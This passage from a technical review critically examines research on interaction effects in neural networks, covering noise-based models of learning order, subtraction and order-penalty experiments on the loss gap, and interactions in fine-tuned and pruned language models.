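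The step that moves the noise from the outputs to the triggers has a more serious problem. Each trigger is multiplied by its weight w_T, so the noise in an effect must be divided by w_T to get the equivalent noise in its trigger. The lemma includes this division, but the assumption that follows omits it and gives every set of the same order the same trigger noise, however strong its effect.

If the division used the weight that the regression is fitting, the shrinkage would disappear. The weight would cancel, so the noise would add the same error for any weights, and the best solution would be w* at every noise level. In regression generally, independent noise in the outputs increases the error but does not favor small weights.

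If the division used the final effects instead, shrinkage would depend on strength as well as order, and strong complex interactions could appear before weak simple ones. For example, under the simplified formula with σ² = 0.01, an order-5 interaction with an effect of 10 would keep 91% of it, while an order-1 interaction with an effect of 0.1 would keep only 20%.

The input noise in the 2023 papers is a better basis for the theorem. Like noise in a trigger, it disturbs an effect in proportion to the effect's size, which gives a reason to keep weights small. But unless the noise is large, the derivation gives only the slower growth with order described earlier. Researchers could address this by estimating the rate of the measured exponential growth for each network and using that rate in place of 2^k.

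The 2024 paper's model also doesn't match the group's account of untrained networks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derive the spindle shape by giving every interaction the same variance. The 2024 paper uses that result as its starting point but then assumes a variance that doubles with each order. For ten variables this only moves the peak from order 5 to order 6, but the two assumptions describe different networks. If every interaction effect had equal independent noise, the difference from the fully masked output would have 1,023 times as much variance for the intact input as for an input with one variable visible. The variance would be the same for both inputs if every output had equal independent noise instead. Measuring outputs across many random initializations would show which assumption is more accurate.

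### Where the order of learning comes from

The factor 4^k in the simplified formula is the product of two factors of 2^k. One comes from the growing noise, and the other from the choice of masked samples, because only one sample in 2^k triggers a set of order k. If the noise were equal at every order, an effect would still be multiplied by 1/(1 + 2^k·σ²). At σ² = 0.1, this is 0.83 at order 1, 0.56 at order 3 and 0.24 at order 5. The network would still learn low orders first, so observing this is not evidence for the 2^k law of noise growth.

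The rarity of high-order triggers reflects the regression more than real training. The regression gives all 1,024 masked copies of an image equal weight, whereas the networks in these experiments learned from whole images. A pattern of five patches might be rare in a dataset for other reasons, but the model includes only one input and its masked copies, not a dataset.

The model doesn't include gradient descent either. It has no steps, batches or learning rate, and the falling noise takes the place of time. The paper assumes that at each moment the network has reached the best solution for the current noise level. It argues that random initial parameters are pure noise and that training gradually reduces this noise. It also cites the lottery ticket hypothesis, the proposal that a small part of a large network, if trained alone from its original starting values, can perform as well as the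 whole. That hypothesis concerns which parameters a network needs, and it doesn't show that the noise in the others falls steadily. The appendix acknowledges that the relation between σ² and the training process is unclear.

Adding gradient descent might make the noise unnecessary. If we apply it directly to the interaction weights in the noise-free regression, starting from zero, it also learns mostly low-order combinations first. With ten variables, the combinations fall into eleven groups, from mostly low-order to mostly high-order, and each group takes about 6.9 times as long to learn as the one before. This isn't a realistic model of training, which adjusts network parameters instead of interaction weights, but it shows that the same regression can produce rising order without noise.

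Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding noise to the parameters late in training, continuing to train until the network has adapted, and then measuring its interactions with the noise switched off. The network should have lost some of its high-order interactions if noise sets the limit on order, but kept them if they are just slow to learn.

### The first phase

The mathematical model applies mainly to the second phase. The first phase is explained in words, as the movement of random initial interactions towards the best solution under high noise. Since that solution has mostly low-order interactions, medium- and high-order interactions have to shrink during this phase.

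This is plausible, but it uses a different mechanism. In the first phase, the noise level stays high and the network has not yet reached the best solution. In the second, the network stays at the best solution while the noise level falls. The paper doesn't derive why the first process should finish before the second begins, or how long either should take. If the noise fell quickly, high-order interactions could start to grow before the initial ones had disappeared, and the two phases would overlap.

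The model also uses no test data, so it cannot predict when the loss gap will widen. It does not distinguish overfitted interactions from useful ones, because its target is the finished network's interactions, which the authors acknowledge probably include overfitted patterns. The regression would treat a memorized label and a correct six-variable rule the same way if they produced the same effects.

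### How much the close fit supports

Ren, Zhang and colleagues compared the model with the image, text and point-cloud networks in which they had observed the two phases. For each sample, they took the salient interactions of the finished network as w*. They used the formula to calculate weaker versions of these interactions at different noise levels σ² and added up their strength at each order. For each epoch in the second phase, they chose the σ² that gave the best match to the measured distribution. The plots show a close match, with σ² decreasing as training proceeds.

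The model has only one adjustable parameter per epoch, while the normalized distribution has ten values, nine of them free to vary, so the model could easily have failed to fit. It would have failed if, for example, order 4 had appeared before order 2, or if strength had moved back and forth between orders. The fit is therefore good evidence that the distribution follows a fairly simple path during the second phase, in which early distributions resemble the final one with the higher orders suppressed.

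The match is much weaker evidence for the noise mechanism. The formula takes the finished network's interactions and returns them unchanged at σ² = 0, so a match at the last epoch is guaranteed. Matching earlier epochs only requires a rule that suppresses high orders more than low ones by an adjustable amount. The version with equal noise at every order also does this, and so does stopping gradient descent early. The paper doesn't compare its formula with either, and it reports no error bars. A fair comparison would give each rule one adjustable number per epoch and measure which leaves the smallest error.

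The calculation needs the finished network, so it also can't predict what a network will learn. It only reconstructs the path to a known end point. The model would produce a rise to order 5 for any network that ended with many order-5 interactions, regardless of how the network learned them, and no such rise for a network that ended with only interactions of orders 1 and 2.

The published comparison covers only the totals at each order. The formula gives a value for every interaction on every sample, so researchers could run a stronger test by comparing these values one by one with the effects already measured.

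The other test would estimate the noise without looking at the distribution over orders. For example, researchers could save the network after each of several consecutive batches and measure how much its outputs on the masked samples fluctuate. They could then set σ² in proportion to the variance of these fluctuations, fixing the constant of proportionality at one epoch and using it at all the others. If the predicted distributions still matched the measured ones, σ² would be a measurable property of training instead of a number chosen, as it is now, to make the curves agree.

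## From single interactions to the generalization of a whole network

The group has tested whether particular interactions cause a network's loss gap by subtracting the suspected interactions from the network's output and by training networks to favor interactions of particular orders.

### Subtracting the interactions that don't generalize

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the subtraction experiment and proposed the three phases of training in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*. They used a reference model to decide which of a network's salient interactions generalize. They then subtracted the effects of the others from the output and recalculated the probability of the correct class, and from that the loss.

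He and colleagues tested this subtraction on VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with Tiny-ImageNet, and on VGG-16 with CUB-200. For the SST-2 film reviews, they used BERT-Medium, BERT-Large, Qwen3-1.7B and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B. The subtraction raised the training loss and barely changed the test loss, so the gap between them narrowed. They concluded that learning non-generalizable interactions is a "direct cause" of the gap. They plot the result but don't state how much the gap narrowed.

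The same pattern can appear without any bad interactions, because subtracting effects usually makes a network less confident. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class log odds of 3 on every training image. On test images, the log odds are 3 in 90% of cases and −3 in the rest. Now halve every output, which is roughly what deleting half of the interactions at random would do on average:

| | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap |
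|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 0.049 | 0.349 | 0.30 |
| Outputs halved | 0.201 | 0.351 | 0.15 |

The training loss quadruples, the test loss hardly changes and the gap between them halves, yet every prediction stays the same. A fair control would delete randomly chosen interactions with the same total strength at each order. If that narrowed the gap just as much, sorting the interactions by whether they generalize would have contributed nothing to the result. Also, the reference model has learned the test labels but not the training labels, which alone makes a rise in training loss more likely.

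The experiment also measures only the net effect of the interactions it removes. Removing them raises the training loss, which shows that on balance they favor the correct label on training images, as we would expect if the network had memorized those images through these interactions. Their effects therefore can't cancel completely on training images, although the group describes cancellation as typical of non-generalizable interactions.

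Even with better controls, subtracting these interactions would not show what causes the gap during training, because a network that had never learned them might have fitted the same images with other ones. Since the test loss barely changed, the removed interactions did little harm on new data. They seem to explain the low training loss better than the network's mistakes on the test set.

### Interactions of a pair in context

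To change the orders that a network learns, the group uses multi-order interactions, which describe a pair of variables i and j instead of a whole set. We choose m other variables to be present, call them the context S, and calculate

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The interaction between variables i and j in a given context is how much they contribute together beyond the sum of what each contributes alone in that context. The multi-order interaction I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is the average of this quantity over all contexts of size m. With ten variables, m runs from 0, where the pair is alone, to 8, where all the other variables are present.

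The order m is not the size of a set that acts together. In a given context, the expression above equals the sum of the AND effects of every set made up of i, j and any members of S. An AND effect of k variables therefore contributes to I⁽ᵐ⁾ whenever the context happens to include its other k − 2 variables. Averaged over contexts, its weight is

(m choose k−2) / (n−2 choose k−2).

The table gives this weight for ten variables.

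| Size of the set | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 6 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A pure pair effect appears at full strength for every m, so a network with only pairwise (order 2) interactions would have as much "high-order" as "low-order" strength by this measure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *Technical Note* that the measure is a "mixture" and defined a purified version, which averages the AND effects of sets with exactly m + 2 variables. The later work on training networks uses the mixed version.

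### The missing middle orders

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) measured the average absolute size of I⁽ᵐ⁾ in image classifiers and in simpler networks trained on tabular data. It was usually large when less than 10% or more than 90% of the variables were present, and small when about half were. They called this U-shaped pattern a representation bottleneck. In December 2025, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* extended the finding to vision transformers, point-cloud networks and language models such as BERT, and reported that the U is visible by about epoch 10 and lasts until training ends.

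This appears to conflict with the group's other work, in which middle orders dominate an untrained network and return late in training, because random variation affects the two measures in opposite ways. The distribution over orders sums absolute effects, so random variation accumulates, most of all at the middle orders, which have the most sets. I⁽ᵐ⁾ averages over contexts before taking the absolute value, so random variation tends to cancel out, and it cancels most at the middle orders because they have the most contexts.

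Suppose the outputs on masked samples are independent noise with standard deviation σ. For ten variables, I⁽⁰⁾ and I⁽⁸⁾ each come from a single context and have a standard deviation of 2σ. I⁽⁴⁾ averages 70 contexts, so its standard deviation is only 2σ/√70, or about 0.24σ. Interaction strength in the same network would therefore peak at order 6 if order is defined by set size, but follow a U shape if it is defined by context size.

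This explanation depends on how the noise is distributed. If the noise were independent and equal in size across the AND effects rather than across the outputs, I⁽ᵐ⁾ would grow steadily with m, from σ at m = 0 to 16σ at m = 8. Calculating both measures on the same untrained network would show whether the hump and the U occur together.

A U shape in a trained network also doesn't show that AND interactions of middle order are missing. Suppose the only AND effects are 1 for each pair of variables and −0.25 for each set of three. Then I⁽ᵐ⁾ is 1 − 0.25m for every pair, which is 1 at m = 0, zero at m = 4 and −1 at m = 8. Its absolute value forms a U, although the network has interactions only of orders 2 and 3. Something like this could easily happen in photographs, where two patches support each other when little else is visible but are redundant when the whole object is visible.

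Deng and colleagues explain the bottleneck by the same averaging. They split each update of the network's parameters into parts belonging to different pairs and values of m. If the gradients for different contexts are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel wherever there are many contexts. The resulting strength of learning is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √(n−2 choose m).

The assumption of independence is much too strong for images. Deng and colleagues divided each image into 256 patches, for which the formula makes learning at the middle orders about 10³⁸ times weaker than at m = 0. To match their measurements, they replaced n with a smaller number, arguing that a network's features are redundant. Because the close match between their theoretical and measured curves relies on this adjustment, it is stronger evidence that averaging weakens the middle orders than that the formula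 correctly describes learning.

### Training networks to favor chosen orders

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* uses two extra loss functions to change the orders a network learns. Both start from pairs of masked copies of an image, in which a fraction r₁ of the patches is visible in one copy and a larger fraction r₂, including all of those, in the other. For each class, the researchers calculate

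Δu = v(larger set) − (r₂/r₁) · v(smaller set).

Subtracting the rescaled output removes the part that grows in proportion to the number of visible patches. The remainder, Δu, depends mostly on interactions whose contexts are around r₁n, and not at all on those with contexts larger than r₂n − 2. The encouraging loss trains the network to classify the image from Δu alone. The suppressing loss pushes the prediction based on Δu towards equal probabilities for all classes. The researchers add one or both to the ordinary classification loss, with adjustable weights.

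They made low-order networks by applying the suppressing loss between 70% and 100% visibility, and high-order networks by applying it between 0% and 50%. The table gives each network's training loss and loss gap, which add up to its test loss. The accuracies come from the corresponding networks in the 2021 paper by Deng and colleagues, who used 50 of the 200 Tiny-ImageNet categories.

| Network and data | Type | Training loss | Loss gap | Test loss | Accuracy (2021) |
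|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 | 86.97% |
| | Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 88.52% |
| | High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 | 88.68% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Low-order | 0.059 | 0.396 | 0.455 | 89.99% |
| | Normal | 0.002 | 0.507 | 0.509 | 90.50% |
| | High-order | 0.002 | 0.614 | 0.616 | 90.84% |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | Low-order | 0.188 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 58.68% |
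| | Normal | 0.016 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 56.00% |
| | High-order | 0.027 | 2.88 | 2.91 | 56.12% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | Low-order | 0.226 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 55.60% |
| | Normal | 0.006 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 56.16% |
| | High-order | 0.011 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 55.36% |

The loss gap rises from low-order to normal to high-order networks in all four cases. The low-order networks also have test losses 11% to 34% lower than those of the normal networks, so their smaller gaps aren't just a result of fitting the training data badly. These results are the best evidence so far that changing interaction order can change the loss gap.

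It is much weaker evidence about mistakes. The low-order networks were less accurate than the normal ones in three of the four cases, while the high-order networks were slightly more accurate than the normal ones in three. The 2025 paper describes the final test accuracies as "surprisingly close". So the high-order networks' larger test losses seem to come mostly from being more confident when they are wrong. This comparison is only approximate because the accuracies may belong to separately trained networks.

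The extra losses change more than interaction order. For the low-order networks, the larger set is the intact image and the smaller set has 70% of the patches. Making Δu uninformative requires the difference between the network's outputs for two classes to be about 70% as large when 30% of the patches are missing. The network is therefore trained on masked images, which is a common way to reduce overfitting. The penalty also becomes harder to satisfy as outputs grow, so it discourages high confidence. One could train a control network on the same masked images with the ordinary loss, then rescale its outputs to the same average size. Any remaining difference in the gap would be better evidence for an effect of order.

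For the high-order networks, the suppressing loss in effect teaches them to be uncertain when a random half of the patches is visible. This complicates another of the paper's findings, that high-order networks make more use of global structure. The evidence for that finding is that they were more accurate when the visible patches formed a central block than when they were scattered at random. But the networks had learned to be uncertain about scattered patches, and had almost never been trained on a central block because a random draw so rarely produces one.

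The paper also compares robustness to adversarial attacks, using networks with five and eight layers trained on tabular data. The attack takes many small steps that raise the network's loss, while keeping each input value within a fixed distance of the original. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Type | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | TV news, 5 layers | TV news, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
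| Low-order | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Normal | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Middle-order | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High-order | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

The figures are the same as those of Deng and colleagues, who describe how they trained these networks. They weighted the extra losses ten times as heavily in the low-order networks as in the high-order ones, and used different ranges of orders than in the loss-gap experiments. Even so, the drop on the census data is too large to ignore. But normal networks are almost as robust as low-order ones, although the U shape means that they have strong high-order interactions too. High-order interactions therefore don't seem to make a network fragile if it also has low-order ones to rely on.

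An earlier intervention targeted the strength of interactions instead of their order. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. If four of eight context variables remain, half of the patterns that need one of them survive, but only 1.4% of those that need four do. Dropout should therefore weaken large patterns most. The researchers also designed a loss that penalizes interactions directly and report that it improved performance. Yet they found that most of the interaction strength came from low-order components, which both dropout and the loss suppressed. Weakening interactions in general may thus reduce overfitting even when they are mostly low-order.

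### How other predictors have fared

Researchers have proposed many other measurements that might predict a network's loss gap. Weight norms measure the size of its parameters. Margins measure how far the score of the correct class exceeds that of the highest-scoring other class. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, measures how much the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. PAC-Bayes bounds combine the training error with a penalty that grows as training moves a distribution over networks further from one chosen in advance.

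In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues ran the standard large test, comparing more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two measures combining sharpness with weight norms had rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398 with the generalization gap. A measure with a rank correlation of 0.36 orders about 68% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues ran another large comparison in 2020. According to *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025), the two studies show that no single measure explains generalization under every change to training.

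Cheng and colleagues at Michigan State University asked whether sharpness and complexity would predict the loss gap better as two separate numbers. They formed 16 pairs from four measures of each. A network that is lower than another on both measures in a pair should have the smaller loss gap, so they counted how often it had the larger one.

The most reliable pairs combined sharpness, measured over a fairly large change in the parameters, with the "function norm", the overall size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. One such pair was wrong in 1.5% to 3.4% of comparisons for ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, with and without batch normalization (a method that rescales activations during training). Its error rate stayed below 7% when the researchers pooled networks with different architectures, optimizers or datasets. But for WideResNet without batch normalization, even the best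 of the 16 pairs was wrong 27.7% of the time.

A network's outputs are sums of interaction effects, so the success of the function norm matters for interactions. Larger outputs alone can widen the loss gap, and they also raise the function norm and the total interaction strength. Part of the relationship between strong interactions and overfitting may therefore come from output size. To add to that explanation, interaction order would need to predict something that the function norm doesn't.

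Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between explaining generalization and improving it. Penalizing large weights often improves test performance, but networks with smaller weights don't always generalize better. Similarly, the extra losses in the bottleneck experiments may reduce the gap even if order predicts it poorly among normally trained networks.

A measure that predicts well in one set of experiments can also fail after a minor change. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, and calculated the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. With a small training set, the path norm was about 10⁵ under one optimizer and near 0.1 under another, Adam. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. The test error barely changed. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was steadier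 but gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

They propose testing every new measure across optimizers, learning rates, and datasets of different difficulty, and over time after training accuracy reaches 100%. Interaction order has an advantage here because it depends only on a network's outputs, so rescaling the parameters in a way that preserves those outputs can't change it. Zhou and colleagues also found that order rises with the share of wrong labels, which is promising. Comparing datasets would be harder, because order depends on how researchers divide the input and what they use as a baseline.

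*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) estimates the generalization gap from the average difference in loss when the training set is slightly altered. The estimate stayed close to the true gap throughout training, though it was somewhat less accurate for a fully connected network on two categories of CIFAR. Interaction order would need similar accuracy to be useful as an early warning for a whole network.

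### A test for interaction order

Interaction order is not among the eight measures that Cheng and colleagues tested or the families of measures that Zhang and Louis survey. The group's own experiments compare orders or training stages within a few networks. A comparison across many networks would show whether order has any predictive value of its own.

Researchers could train about 200 networks on one dataset, varying the architecture, optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and number of training images. They would stop training each network at the same training loss, so that differences in how well the networks fit their training data couldn't explain differences in the generalization gap. For every network, they would then use the same images, divided into the same input variables, to calculate the average interaction order, weighted by interaction strength.

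These calculations should use only training images and no reference model, so that the predictor contains no information about the test data. At the group's reported speed, measuring 50 images in each of 200 networks would take about 100 hours.

The main question would be whether average order improves a prediction based on the function norm and sharpness. Researchers could fit the prediction on some architectures and test it on others. WideResNet without batch normalization would be a good test case, because order would clearly improve the prediction if it ranked those networks correctly. Researchers should also predict the test error, because the bottleneck experiments suggest that order may affect a network's confidence without affecting how often it is wrong.

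## Fine-tuned and pruned language models

When training starts from random weights, the first interactions are noise because the network hasn't learned anything yet. A pretrained language model starts with interactions it acquired from huge amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses for a narrower task. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang et al., May 2026) argues that fine-tuning follows a similar course to training from scratch, briefly removing noise and then adding interactions that don't generalize. But calling the removed interactions noise requires separate evidence here, because the model may have learned them for good reason.

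### Sorting the interactions

The score for a target response is the sum of the log odds of its tokens (words or word fragments), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its score is 2.2 + 0 = 2.2, although the model would produce both tokens only 45% of the time. The researchers analyzed only the first token of each response in their experiments.

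Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were fine-tuned on GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions. The two Qwen models were also trained on a legal reasoning dataset, and Gemma-3-4B was trained on Dolly, a set of 15,000 general instructions and responses. Their developers had already tuned all of these models to follow instructions or chat, so the experiments show the effect of further fine-tuning, not of fine-tuning a raw pretrained model.

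The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training lasted for 30 passes through the data, with 64 examples per step. They sorted the salient interactions at each step into three groups:

- Removed interactions were salient before fine-tuning but are not salient now.
- Preserved interactions have been salient at every measurement so far.
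- Newly emerged interactions are all the others that are salient now.

Under these definitions, an original interaction that drops below the threshold once and then returns counts as newly emerged. Suppose 100 interactions are salient at the start, and each has an 80% chance of being above the threshold at any later measurement. At the first measurement, 80 would count as preserved, 20 as removed and none as newly emerged. By the tenth, about 11 would count as preserved, 20 as removed and 69 as newly emerged, even though the model had learned nothing.

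This looks like early removal followed by steady growth. It can't fully explain the published results, because the preserved set in those results hardly changed after the first 1,000 steps, while in this example it keeps shrinking. Counting an interaction as new only if it was absent before fine-tuning would avoid the problem.

### A short stage of removal

Zhang and colleagues found that most removal happened very early, for example within the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, their positive and negative effects almost completely cancelled, and almost none had a match in the comparison model. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their strength had a match. A few fairly reliable interactions emerged in this early stage. Many more interactions emerged later, as the gap between training and test loss grew, and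 most of these were high-order and cancelled each other out.

The early stage is short compared with 30 passes, but not with ordinary fine-tuning. A thousand steps cover 64,000 examples, slightly more than one pass through GoEmotions. The result doesn't support the paper's suggestion that a small number of examples is enough to remove much of the noise. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that the developers of Olmo 3 used two passes and those of DeepSeek-R1 two or three. Much of the "overfitting stage" is therefore training that many developers would never do.

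The learning rate may also affect when the stage ends. It rose during the first tenth of training, which would be about 2,700 steps if the researchers used all of GoEmotions. At step 1,000 it would have reached 37% of its peak, so some of the later growth in interactions could come from larger updates. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate would test this.

### Were the removed interactions noise?

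Almost none of the removed interactions had a match in the second model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they are non-generalizable. The researchers used a second model that had already been fine-tuned on the same data, so an interaction that both models lost during fine-tuning would count as non-generalizable even though they had once shared it. The right comparison is with the second model before its fine-tuning.

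The paper also reports that removed and late-emerging interactions contribute little on average, and that predictions from them alone have a high test loss. These results mostly repeat the finding about cancellation, because all three measures depend on the sum of a group's effects. If the effects sum to zero, the average contribution is zero and the predicted probability is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69.

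Trivial changes to a prompt can also change a model's interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small formatting changes to multiple-choice prompts, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In its case studies, 60% to 80% of salient interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's output stayed the same. High-order interactions were the least stable.

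Many of these changes wouldn't move an interaction across the salience threshold, so the percentages aren't directly removal rates, but they do show that removal rates need a baseline. If changing the letter case removes 30% of a model's interactions and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning remove 35%, fine-tuning has had little effect beyond that of a formatting change.

Qin and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions had more stable interactions, mainly at low orders, which fits the finding that fine-tuning strengthens simple interactions that the model already has. The high-order interactions stayed almost as unstable as before. This suggests that "denoising" at most reduces the number of high-order interactions, without making the remaining ones more reliable.

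### Whether fine-tuning teaches reliable patterns

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely teaches reliable new interactions, partly because few of the new ones have a match in another model. That test misses any correct fact that only one of the models has learned. Fine-tuning the comparison model on the same data reduces this problem, because both models can then learn the fact. But a weaker model may fail to learn it, or may identify it from different words in the prompt. On GoEmotions, the researchers used Llama-2-7B, the oldest of the four models, as the comparison model for the other three. They had no comparison model for Gemma, so the evidence for Gemma comes only from order and cancellation.

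A direct test would be to ask the model about the facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) separates three effects by measuring accuracy on three sets of facts. Accuracy on known facts in the training data shows whether the model has learned the task format, accuracy on unknown facts in the training data shows whether it has acquired new knowledge, and accuracy on known facts left out of the training data shows how much it has forgotten. Measuring interactions on the same three sets would show whether correct answers about newly learned facts come with interactions that the matching test rejects.

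Other research partly supports the pessimistic conclusion. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning a model on some identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, helped it with others. The model learned only 5.8% of 379 identifiers that it had got wrong at first and that were not in its training data. It was far more likely to learn those it could sometimes produce by random sampling before fine-tuning. But these identifiers are codes that follow no general rule, so this is a very hard test of generalization.

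Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stick to What You Know* that a model makes up fewer facts if its fine-tuning examples contain only claims it could already recall consistently. This is a good reason to be careful about teaching new facts through fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn new skills or new ways to use what it has already learned.

### When to stop

Zhang and colleagues propose using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. They report losses but no task accuracy. Most importantly, they don't test whether stopping by interactions gives a better model than stopping when validation loss is lowest.

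*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) makes a theoretical case for short training. If a pretrained model is already close to what the task requires, it has little left to learn, while errors build up the longer training continues. But the theory's best stopping time can't be calculated in practice.

Kopiczko and colleagues show why accuracy matters. They trained base models on long worked solutions, always for 51,200 updates, and varied how often they repeated each example. The table gives average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the share of training tokens that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly.

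| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Olmo3-7B training tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Olmo's accuracy more than doubled while its validation loss rose substantially. Part of the gain came from learning to finish its answers, which single-pass models did only 24% of the time. The researchers suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had. That would be consistent with the claim that fine-tuning teaches little, but not with the claim that continued training is mostly harmful. Qwen3-4B, however, lost more than half of its best accuracy with too much repetition.

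Validation loss can rise without the model making more mistakes, because it measures the probability of one exact response, while a multiple-choice answer depends on which option is most likely. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) observed this during pretraining. If the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the loss on the wrong one rises from 2.2 to 3.5, the model is more likely to choose correctly despite the higher loss on the right option. *Don't stop me now* (2026) cites another cause, a few examples with extremely large losses. If the loss on one example in 100 rises from 1 to 21, the average rises by 0.2 even if the other predictions don't change.

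A growing loss gap is thus an unreliable sign that a fine-tuned model is getting worse, and interactions that merely track the gap would be equally unreliable. For interactions to be useful for early stopping, selecting checkpoints by them would have to work better than selecting by validation accuracy. They should also be compared with Kopiczko and colleagues' proposed rule of adding no more passes once the model predicts nearly all of its training tokens correctly.

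### Pruning a finished network

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which interactions pruning eliminates. They pruned two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, without retraining them afterwards. They counted an interaction as preserved if it was still salient and had the same sign after pruning. "Low-order" here means orders 1 to 3.

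| | End of first phase | End of second phase |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 parameters removed | 14.6% | 39.7% |
| VGG-19 parameters removed | 59.8% | 77.4% |
| Test accuracy | about 92.1% | about 10.3% |
| Low-order strength preserved | 82% | 10% |
| High-order strength preserved | 30% | 1% |
| Cancellation among removed interactions | 96% | 75% |

In a third phase, few of the original interactions remained, and accuracy stayed near 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten categories. The networks could therefore lose most of their high-order interactions without losing accuracy, but not most of their low-order ones.

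Cancellation may explain this better than order does. If 96% of the removed strength cancels, the removal has little net effect on the output for the intact image, regardless of the interactions' order. Comparing low- and high-order interactions that cancel to the same degree would be more informative. The preserved share also doesn't show whether a pruned network has fewer high-order interactions or has replaced the old ones with new ones.

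Li and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model by removing either one block of layers or 3% to 15% of the hidden dimensions. They pruned six larger image classifiers in the same way. Across these models, pruning that did little damage preserved about 70% of low-order strength and 15% of high-order strength, while damaging pruning preserved 40% and 10%. The loss of low-order strength therefore distinguishes the two cases much better than the loss of high-order strength.

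The researchers judged damage to the language models by the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, not by accuracy on tasks. Their limit for LLaMA-3.1-8B was a rise of 1.0, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token to 37% of its original value. Some of the removals they class as harmless could therefore noticeably weaken the model.

They call the disappearance of low-order interactions the "direct cause" of the damage, but the evidence is a correlation. A larger disturbance to the weights would both raise the model's loss and remove more low-order interactions. High-order interactions combine more of the model's outputs, so even random changes to the weights should disrupt them first. Adding random noise to the weights until the loss rises as much as it does under pruning would show whether pruning affects interactions differently.

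Pruning is not training in reverse, because the two can remove interactions for different reasons. Training changes weights to lower the loss, so interactions may disappear because removing them helps lower it. Pruning without retraining damages the network, and the most fragile interactions disappear first. Some of them may be noise, but a correct rule that needs six inputs could be just as fragile.

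A follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues went beyond correlation by training pairs of networks together on Tiny-ImageNet and penalizing interactions that the two didn't share. VGG-16 and AlexNet networks trained this way stayed accurate at higher pruning ratios than networks trained without the penalty. This suggests that discouraging unshared interactions makes a network more robust to pruning. Penalizing randomly chosen interactions by the same amount would show whether sharing matters or whether weakening any interactions would have the same effect.

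### Cost and the choice of words

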